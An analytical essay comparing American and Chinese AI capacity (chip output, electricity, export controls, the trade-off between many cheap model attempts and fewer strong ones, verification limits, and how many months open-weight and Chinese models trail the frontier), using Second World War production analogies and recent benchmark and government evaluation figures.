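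These are projections, and other measures and assumptions give Huawei a larger share. Goujon and colleagues estimate that Chinese factories could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, depending on how many are defective and how much factory capacity goes to AI. The top of that range would match the number of Blackwell chips that Nvidia shipped in the year to autumn 2025, though the memory shortage would probably leave many of the processors unfinished. Measured by how fast the chips can move data instead of how fast they calculate, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent. Epoch also modelled a very generous case for 2030, in which China increases the silicon it devotes to HBM 18-fold. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make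 in 2028.

Soviet factories built the T-34 in large numbers by keeping it simple. Chipmakers have much less scope to trade quality for quantity, because a finer process also produces more computing power from each wafer. A factory using a cruder process produces less computing power in total, and its chips use more electricity to do the same work. The American lead in total computing power therefore comes from a narrow technical edge held by a handful of companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States. If China matched that edge, it could produce computing power in large quantities very quickly, because it already has the electricity, builders and money.

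### Power to spare and power in a queue

China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States roughly 200, Freedom Frequency reports. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none. Capacity is what a plant can produce at full output, and many of the Chinese additions are solar and wind farms that run well below it most of the time. The gap is smaller for electricity actually generated. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, puts Chinese generation in 2024 at nearly two and a half times the American level, up from a third in 2000.

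AI needs only a small part of this electricity. All the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of how much power Chinese chips need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts (MW). The site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

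At Horinger's efficiency, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would together need about 2 GW. On Wang's figures, China adds that much generating capacity in about three days. Even if only a fifth of the new capacity were running at any moment, two weeks of additions would be enough to power the chips.

Goujon and colleagues estimated how much electricity would be available for data centres in 2030, counting only reliable power at $80 or less per megawatt-hour. They found that China would have enough spare electricity for 280 GW of data centres, more than double the American figure, partly because most of its coal plants now run less than half the time. Because Chinese chips use more energy, that electricity would support about as much computing as 110 GW of data centres with Nvidia hardware. This would still be enough to match American compute if China had the chips to use it, which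 for now it does not.

The United States has the opposite problem. If Nvidia's chips are 2.5 times as efficient as those at Horinger, the chips it makes in 2026 will need nearly 20 GW, and most of them will go to American sites. The country has been adding about 30 GW of generating capacity a year for all uses. Power plants that connected to the grid in 2023 had waited an average of five years, compared with less than two for those that connected between 2000 and 2007. The wait for a large transformer now averages more than two years.

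Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated what such waiting costs. They built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems and ran it for ten countries, over a life of twelve years. It covers construction, equipment, electricity, staff, taxes, the time from approval to first operation, and expected revenue, with later income worth less than earlier income. The data come from public records, analysts' research and industry interviews. An American site of this kind has a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. These are the losses from several changes:

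| Change to a 100 MW American site | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Three months' delay | $178 million |

Delay is expensive because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The cost of electricity matters less because it is under 5 per cent of that revenue. Cheap land and labour do not help much either, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the initial cost and their prices are about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United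 States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries.

The ranking of costs depends on the price of compute. The model assumes that customers pay $10 an hour for each GB200 unit and that operators sell 70 per cent of the available hours. If a glut pushed prices down, each month of delay would lose less revenue, and electricity would take a larger share of what remained. The costs of a year's delay and of doubled electricity prices differ by only about $100 million, so compute prices would not have to fall enormously to close the gap. China is also not one of the ten countries, and an investor's loss is not the same as a loss of national strength.

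Even so, the result fits what companies do. Many American developers now burn gas on site while they wait for a grid connection. The first Colossus site, in Tennessee, uses turbines with a capacity of about 460 MW. This power usually costs more per unit than the grid's, but it can bring a site into use a year or more earlier. Wartime planners also paid extra to get factories working sooner. Turbine supply is limited, though, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028.

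China gains little from its cheap and plentiful power while chips are scarce. Expensive power is tolerable for America as long as it arrives quickly. The model supports Pham's complaint about seven-year waits to connect to the grid, at least for places such as northern Virginia, but gives much less support to the fear that China will win because its electricity is cheaper.

### Export controls and wartime embargoes

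Each side in the Second World War tried to cut off the other's materials. In 1941 the United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped selling it. Within months Japan went to war, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Its conquests then deprived the United States of about nine tenths of its natural rubber. American companies turned to synthetic rubber and raised output from a few thousand tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Germany made fuel from coal, which kept its air force flying until Allied bombers wrecked the plants in 1944.

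American controls on AI chips resemble these embargoes in purpose, but they slow growth without reducing existing capacity. A data centre that can buy no more chips keeps running the ones it has, whereas an air force without fuel stops flying. Controls on the inputs to chip factories have a stronger effect, because Huawei uses up its memory stocks as it builds chips, and lithography machines need spare parts and foreign engineers. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing such machines in China, which could reduce Chinese factories' current output.

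The current export controls leak, as wartime blockades did through neutral countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese firms also knew that a ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was coming and bought more than 10 million stacks before it took effect.

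The US government has also loosened its export controls. In January 2026 it began to consider licences to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100 and about the same arithmetic power. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the rule could allow up to a million exports. That would be more compute than Huawei will produce in all of 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against such sales and calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

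China restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants Chinese developers to buy domestic ones. This policy has no obvious parallel in the Second World War.

Beijing's policy makes sense if the controls are speeding up the growth of a Chinese chip industry, and there is good evidence that in some areas they are. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, lost access to American tools in 2022 and turned to local suppliers, which now reportedly provide more than half of its equipment. By early 2026 it had 13 per cent of the world market for these chips. Since the spring of 2024, sales in China by the five leading foreign toolmakers (excluding lithography) have shrunk by about 3 per cent a year, while sales by the five leading Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 per cent a year. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the market.

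Software may follow, because Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's work, and the faults they find help Huawei improve the next version. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. But DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

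The substitution argument is easy to overstate, because China set out to make its own advanced chips in 2015, years before the main controls. The controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to do what the state already wanted. As with synthetic rubber, substitution has gone fastest where the methods were already widely known, and slowest in lithography, where they are not and where delays hold back nearly everything that follows. On this evidence, the controls are widening the gap in compute this decade and probably helping China narrow it in the next. Whether that trade-off favors the United States depends on how much can change in AI before about 2030, including whether extra compute speeds up research enough to matter.

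China can also withhold materials, an option wartime enemies lost once they stopped trading with each other. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cables. Data centres need huge quantities of these cables. In 2023 China restricted exports of germanium and gallium in response to American chip controls. In October 2025 it announced that magnets made anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence if they contained 0.1 per cent or more of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed the rule for a year under a trade truce. Those magnets are used in chipmaking machines, drones and robots. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop.

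## Does quality still trade against quantity when software can be copied?

In the war, building better tanks usually meant building fewer. Nobody has to choose between a few good copies of an AI model and many poor ones, because a finished model is nearly free to copy. But running the copies takes chips and electricity, and better models tend to use more of both for each task. People therefore still have to choose between using a better model less and a weaker model more, and which works better depends largely on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

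### What each copy costs

The cost of a tank force is roughly the design cost plus the number of tanks times the cost of each, and the tanks account for nearly all of it. For an AI model, the total is the training cost plus the number of tasks times the running cost of each, and the number of copies hardly matters. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task costs 10 cents to run. If the model does a billion tasks, the developer spends $1.10 on each. If it does 100 billion, the developer spends 11 cents on each. Heavy use makes a better model cheap per task by spreading the training cost, but building more Panther tanks did not spread the cost of their armour, because each one needed the same amount of plate.

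Inference compute limits how many copies can work at once. Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that limit from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027. It calculates how many of Nvidia's GB300 processors the memory could supply, then multiplies by the number of agents each processor can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model that carries out long tasks. Running day and night, agents based on today's most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

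On those figures, the chips that run one top agent could run between 11 and 57 cheaper ones. Even 11 is more than the corrected ratio of T-34s to Panthers. So a buyer of AI work faces much the same choice as a wartime ministry, but can change the mix from hour to hour. If a rival obtains the better model's weights, the two sides differ only in their chips.

### Exchanging compute for ability

A simple relation shows what a stock of chips can do:

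tasks completed = compute × success rate ÷ compute per attempt

With 1,000 units of compute, a model that uses 10 units per attempt and succeeds 40 per cent of the time completes 40 tasks. A weaker model that uses 1 unit per attempt and succeeds 10 per cent of the time completes 100. This comparison assumes that a failed attempt wastes only compute and that someone notices the failure and tries again. If so, China would need models that complete about seven times as many tasks per unit of compute to match the American lead of about seven to one in compute.

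Prices for circuit analysis illustrate the trade-off between quality and quantity. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions about analogue circuits, asking each question three times and using another model to grade the answers. In November 2026, a score of about 88 per cent cost less than $3 for all 150 answers, and the top score of 98 per cent cost about $28. If the score is treated as the share of answers that are right, the cheaper model gives at least eight times as many right answers per dollar. But about 12 per cent of its answers are wrong, compared with under 2 per cent for the leader, so an engineer who could not spot the mistakes would gladly pay the extra $25.

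Trying again can make up for a low success rate. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second try at the same question may go differently. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time therefore has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two tries, and an 87 per cent chance in four. A model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time needs about 1,600 tries to reach an 80 per cent chance.

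| Success rate per try | Tries needed for an 80% chance | Average tries per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 16 | 10 |
| 1% | 161 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 1,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough | None solved |

With a perfect check, the 0.1 per cent model is the better buy only if each of its tries costs less than 1/400 of a try by the 40 per cent model. Li and Bye's ratios of 11 to 57 are well below the 400 needed. At those ratios, though, a cheap model that succeeded about 4 per cent of the time would be the better buy, if its attempts took no longer.

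Success rates as low as 0.1 per cent are common in long tasks, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step does so only about 0.5 per cent of the time, a roughly hundredfold difference. But if the weaker model's user can check every step and repeat only the failed ones, it needs just 11 per cent more attempts than a model that never makes mistakes. Much of the work of building AI agents is adding such checks, for example by running a program's tests after each change.

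Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, see a strategic opening for mass in AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they imagine six mathematicians looking for a new way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. At $20,000 a month each, the team would cost well over $1 million a year and might produce one promising idea in that time. The three writers estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. An AI attempt would then be worth making even if it were only a few millionths as likely to succeed as the team's. They conclude that strategic advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts and more on abundant compute.

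The arithmetic is right when each attempt has a small but nonzero chance of success. But a thousand algorithms based on the same wrong idea amount to one attempt, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

### When more tries stop helping

An average success rate of 27 per cent can mean that a model has a 27 per cent chance at every problem, or that it nearly always solves some problems and never solves the rest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how much this matters, using published answers to 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved the average problem on 27 per cent of tries. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96 per cent of them. Ten tries actually solved 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

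Iyengar, who works at Microsoft Research India, also came close to a direct test of mass against quality. He compared rules for spending a fixed budget of compute on each problem, with a simulated check that accepted or rejected the answers. One try with a model of 8 billion weights used 1 unit of compute and one with a model of 70 billion used nearly 9, while budgets ran from 4 to 256 units. On MATH, always using the model with the most accuracy per unit of compute did worst, at about 20 percentage points below the best possible allocation. Always using the strongest model fell 12 points short because the small budgets were not enough for a single try. Many tries with a weaker model made sense when the budget allowed nothing better, and with 4 units, three tries with the 8-billion model reached 36 per cent. At large budgets, the strongest model was close to the best choice.

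Returns to quantity also diminished quickly on harder work. On programming-contest problems, using the contests' public tests to check solutions, Iyengar's planner reached 2.9 per cent success with a budget of 4 units and 15.3 per cent with 256, so 64 times the compute raised the success rate about fivefold. These models are old and weak by current standards, and stronger ones would solve many more of the same problems. But returns probably also diminish quickly on problems at the edge of a newer model's ability.

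Compute can also go into one longer attempt. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users pay for these steps by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that reasoning makes up a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost of such runs. Higher effort settings often bring only small gains in accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' circuit test, going from about 88 to 95 per cent cost about $5 more, and the last 3.5 points another $20. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as its sibling Gemini 4 Argon. Those last points may be well worth having, since a chip with one bad circuit can be useless, but they use up compute that could have answered many easier questions.

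Agents in a large team can all attempt the same task, or they can divide it among themselves. Dividing it helps most when the parts are separate, such as the modules of a large program. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, adding agents can't make the whole task more than ten times faster. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that such limits could delay runaway progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Iyengar notes that studies of agent teams find that results depend on how many agents there are, how they are organised and how much they differ.

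Managing compute well helps a little. Iyengar simulated a rule that stopped work on each programming problem at the first accepted answer. The rule matched the original plan's success rate and used 5 to 25 per cent less compute. Moving the saved compute to unsolved problems raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point, because most of those problems were beyond every available model.

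### When nobody can check the answer

Repeated attempts solve a task only if someone picks out the right one. As *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, users without a reliable check have to combine the answers, for instance by majority vote. In Iyengar's MATH data, at least one of Llama's thousands of attempts was right for 98 per cent of the problems, but the majority answer was right for only about 43 per cent. Voting cancels random errors, but it selects the wrong answer when a model usually makes the same mistake.

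Geometry problems show the same gap on a smaller scale. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that doubling the tries from 8 to 16 raised the share of hard problems with at least one right answer from 60 to 69 per cent. But accuracy stayed at 38 per cent when a trained verifier helped choose the final answer, because the selection method did not pick out the additional right answers.

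An imperfect check hurts a weak model far more than a strong one. Suppose a check passes 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time, then out of 100 answers, 38 right ones and 3 wrong ones pass, so 93 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If a model is right 0.1 per cent of the time, then out of 100,000 answers, 95 right ones and nearly 5,000 wrong ones pass. Fewer than 2 per cent of the accepted answers are right, and generating more answers does not raise that share.

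Iyengar gives the general formula for this ceiling as τp ÷ (τp + f(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate, τ is the share of right answers that pass the check and f is the share of wrong answers that pass. For the weak model to reach 80 per cent, the check could let through only about one wrong answer in 4,000. Software that verifies formal mathematical proofs is at least that strict, but few other checks are.

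Real checks are often much less accurate than one that accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. A common check is to ask another AI model to judge the answer. On a set of 500 maths problems, Iyengar found that a judge drawn at random from a panel of eight accepted 93 per cent of right answers and 51 per cent of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so taking nine votes instead of one left the final success rate almost unchanged and raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53 per cent. On GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions, nine votes helped by 1 to 5 percentage points.

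Software tests are stricter, but they miss more errors as models improve. Iyengar compared the original tests for a set of short programming tasks with a larger set added later. The original tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31 per cent of those written by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are presumably closer to being right, so their faults are harder to catch. Checks can also reject correct work. When an agent had one attempt at fixing each of a set of real software bugs, filtering its fixes through an AI verifier cut the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent.

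Quantity substitutes for quality best in code-breaking, formal mathematics and some kinds of programming, where wrong answers are easy to detect. It is a poor substitute in diplomacy or military planning, because a general cannot fight the same campaign 1,600 times and keep the best result, and simulations are only as good as their assumptions.

### Falling prices and the value of more chips

Wartime factories halved the cost of a T-34 in two years, but AI prices are falling much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47 per cent a quarter. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond,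 a hard subset of the GPQA science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

The cost of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition forces the price down. The circuit test fits this pattern. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 became the first model to score 90 per cent, at a cost of $79.33 for the 150 answers. By November, a model called Hy4 had reached that score for $4.77, a 17-fold drop in five months.

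Other measures show a slower fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for each model's ability, and found that the price per token fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of roughly 10 to 60 per cent. Zhu's data do not establish that the price per completed task fell. Zhang and colleagues found that the cost of a fully correct answer to the same circuit question had risen, because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell.

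These findings are compatible. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and a buyer who shops around can switch to it at once. Zhu follows prices across the market, where many buyers pay for more capable models than last year's. Zhu also had cost data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's price frontier, and says that the index cannot test the 13-fold figure. That figure is the better guide to what a fixed standard of work costs a buyer who shops around. It is a poor guide to total spending, and it does not cover work that no model does well enough yet. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that none of the six models it tried on tasks from its own office met the standard it sets for employees.

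A 13-fold annual fall erodes the advantage of having more chips for some kinds of work but not for others. Suppose China has a seventh of America's compute and both countries can use the cheapest models. In nine months, China could do as much work of a given standard as America can do today, without adding a chip. At the slower rate for older abilities, it would take 15 months. If the job has a fixed size, such as translating every technical manual in an army's stores, the extra American chips soon stop mattering. If more work is always useful, as in searching for flaws in a rival's software, both countries can do 13 times as much after a year, and America can still do seven times as much as China.

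Some of the fall also depends on having new chips. Epoch AI's figures for agentic inference showed that chips have improved faster at running agents than at raw arithmetic. A country that cannot buy new chips gets only the savings from better software.

So far, cheaper AI has made companies want more chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. But demand may eventually fall behind supply. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the planned capacity earned today's prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers are on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They think a glut is possible. In a glut, much of the equipment owned by the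 country with the most chips would sit idle, at least until new uses were found.

Better AI models can also be cheaper, which was seldom true of better tanks. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues from Epoch AI's figures that free rivals threaten leading developers less than it seems, because the leaders' new models both perform better and cost less to run at any given level of performance. If so, the side with the best researchers would have an advantage in quantity too. The circuit test supports this only in part. OpenAI and Google had the cheapest models at scores of 70 and 80 per cent, but the cheapest at 60 per cent was Qwen 3.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

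### The same flaw in every copy

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same blind spots. If 1,000 machines each have a 5 per cent chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, about 50 will fail each day, and a commander can plan for that. If they all run the same model and meet the same confusing situation, all 1,000 may fail together on one day in twenty. The average number of failures is the same, but the force can lose all its machines at once, and an enemy who discovers the confusing situation can choose when that happens. Tanks of one type also shared faults, as the Panthers' breakdowns at Kursk showed, but their crews did not all make the same mistakes.

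Zhang and colleagues' test includes questions that expose such blind spots. Some of its circuits look like textbook designs but work differently because one part has been changed. Many models name the textbook design and answer as if the circuit were unchanged. In several cases, a model correctly identifies the changed part in its written reasoning but still gives the wrong name. Claude Fable 5, the first model to pass 90 per cent overall, misread one added component in all three trials. Running more copies of it would have repeated the error. The newest leading models make no such mistakes on the two main look-alike circuits, so in this case better models solved a problem that more copies would not have solved.

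Developers can correct a flaw in every copy at once by sending out new weights, whether the copies run in drones or in a data centre, provided they find the flaw before an opponent does. A side could also protect itself by running several different models, much as an air force avoids relying on one type of engine, but this helps less than one might hope. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same maths problems. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Iyengar also examined the records of 175 agent systems, built by many teams, on 500 real software faults. All 175 systems had failed to repair the same 26 faults.

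## How fast can a rival match a better model?

An army that captures a tank can study its gun and armour, but it needs drawings, machine tools and a factory to build a thousand more. Three intact American B-29 bombers came down in the Soviet Union in 1944, and the Soviet copy, the Tu-4, did not fly until 1947. By contrast, someone who copies an AI model's weights needs only chips to run many copies of the model, and a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a pocket-sized drive.

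Few rivals ever get the weights of the best model, though. Most have to catch up with less.

### What leaks and what stays behind

Published research gives a rival an idea and, often more usefully, the knowledge that the idea works. That can save months of failed experiments. But a paper rarely comes with the training data, the full code or a list of abandoned approaches, and the rival still has to pay for a training run. American engineers can also learn from Chinese research, such as DeepSeek's technical reports on its V2 and V3 models.

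A rival can learn some of what a paper leaves out by hiring researchers who know it. Researchers who change jobs still know which experiments are worth running, and the law mostly allows them to use that knowledge. The law professor Abiri explains in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that trade-secret law and employment contracts can protect specific information but not general skill. The new employer still lacks the old one's code, data and computers. At present, hiring may well help the leader more than the follower. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that American salaries and computing power draw many Chinese researchers to the United States.

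A rival can also make the same discovery independently. Engineers in Beijing and San Francisco read the same papers and run into the same problems, and each American release shows everyone else what is possible. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. That difference should give China more separate attempts at each problem. A developer that finds a method for itself understands it fully, but it has to run all the experiments, and dozens of companies sharing one-seventh as much compute as America has cannot run many large ones.

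Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. With only a customer's access, the follower sends the leader's model many questions, keeps the answers that pass some check, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives it worked examples of good code or reasoning for far less than it would cost to work out how to produce them. It doesn't get the weights or the methods behind the answers, and it learns little about subjects on which the leader's model refuses to help. The follower also has to wait until it can use the leader's model, so distillation alone would always leave it behind.

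It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Wang thinks it has helped them stay fairly close to the American companies. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of distilling an Anthropic model. It cites Kimi K3's weak results on hacking tests as some support for the charge. Those results are thin evidence, because a distilled model might well be weak where its source refuses to answer, but so would a model whose developer had put little effort into teaching it to hack.

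Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so a rival doesn't need to imitate it. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. A rival needs those too if it wants to build the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. The strongest American models are closed and the strongest open ones are Chinese, so open releases now transfer more technology from China to America than the other way. They also let Chinese developers build on one another's work.

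A rival that steals a private model gets everything an open release would have given it, possibly before anyone outside the developer has used the model. Abiri cites two breaches from 2023. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and developers soon built a family of models from it. At OpenAI, an intruder obtained internal details about AI development. Neither breach gave anyone the weights of the best model of its day. If a rival did steal those weights, the lead in models would disappear at once. It would then start to reopen, because the thief would not have the team, data and code that were already producing the successor. The thief would have to keep stealing to keep up, and would still have fewer chips to run the copies on.

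### The gap in months

Analysts usually measure how far behind a model is by taking its score on a set of benchmarks (standard tests) and calculating how much earlier a rival's model first reached that score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so figures taken on release days make followers look closer than they usually are.

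An American model has held first place since 2023 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, it put the average lag in early 2026 at four months. The lag was longer for hacking, at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

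In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December and matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February in hacking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks than on narrow tasks.

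| Source | Models behind the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Frequency (Wang), November 2026 | Chinese developers | 6–9 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Chinese models, average | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight models, average | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
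| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Wang does not explain how he arrived at his estimate of six to nine months, which is close to what the government testers found and about two to three times Raschka's figure. Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI saw the gap in hacking shrink in 2026, while CAISI, according to The Decoder, thought in the spring that the overall gap was widening.

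### Why benchmarks mislead

How Kimi K3 compared with American models depended on the test. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the release had reset the race overnight. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could take control of the target, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks. In a simulated break-in at a company, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

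The coding ranking came from Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Such votes measure what people notice in the requests they happen to make. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 index concluded the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model just 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The previous year's edition had used Arena ratings to put the American lead at 1.7 per cent. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so a percentage lead means very little. With ratings near 1,400, a lead of 1.7 per cent is 24 points, which means users prefer the leader's answer about 53 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't show how many months the other side needs to catch up.

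Easy tests hide differences in another way. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of school competition mathematics and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5, so neither had much room to do better. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on CAISI's own software test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

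Public benchmarks may also favour followers, because developers can tune models to them or accidentally include the questions in training data. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones.

Measured lags also leave out models that outsiders cannot test. If an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese company waits one month, a measured lag of six months is really eight. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first offered only to selected organisations, suggests how much they can matter. It scored 57 per cent in CAISI's hacking test, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, and 21 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36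 percentage points, nearly twice its 20-point gap with GPT-5.5.

Other errors make the gap look too wide. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help than the scores suggest. A tester who didn't know about Z.ai's recommended prompt would have underrated GLM-5.2, whose mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Dating a model from the release of its weights overstates the delay if the company sold access earlier, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Comparisons limited to open-weight models leave out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

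The indexes are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 152 and GPT-5.5, released three days later, a score of 158, with uncertainty ranges of 148 to 159 and 155 to 166. Such an overlap doesn't show that the two models are equal, but it does mean that an estimated lag of four months could easily be three or six.

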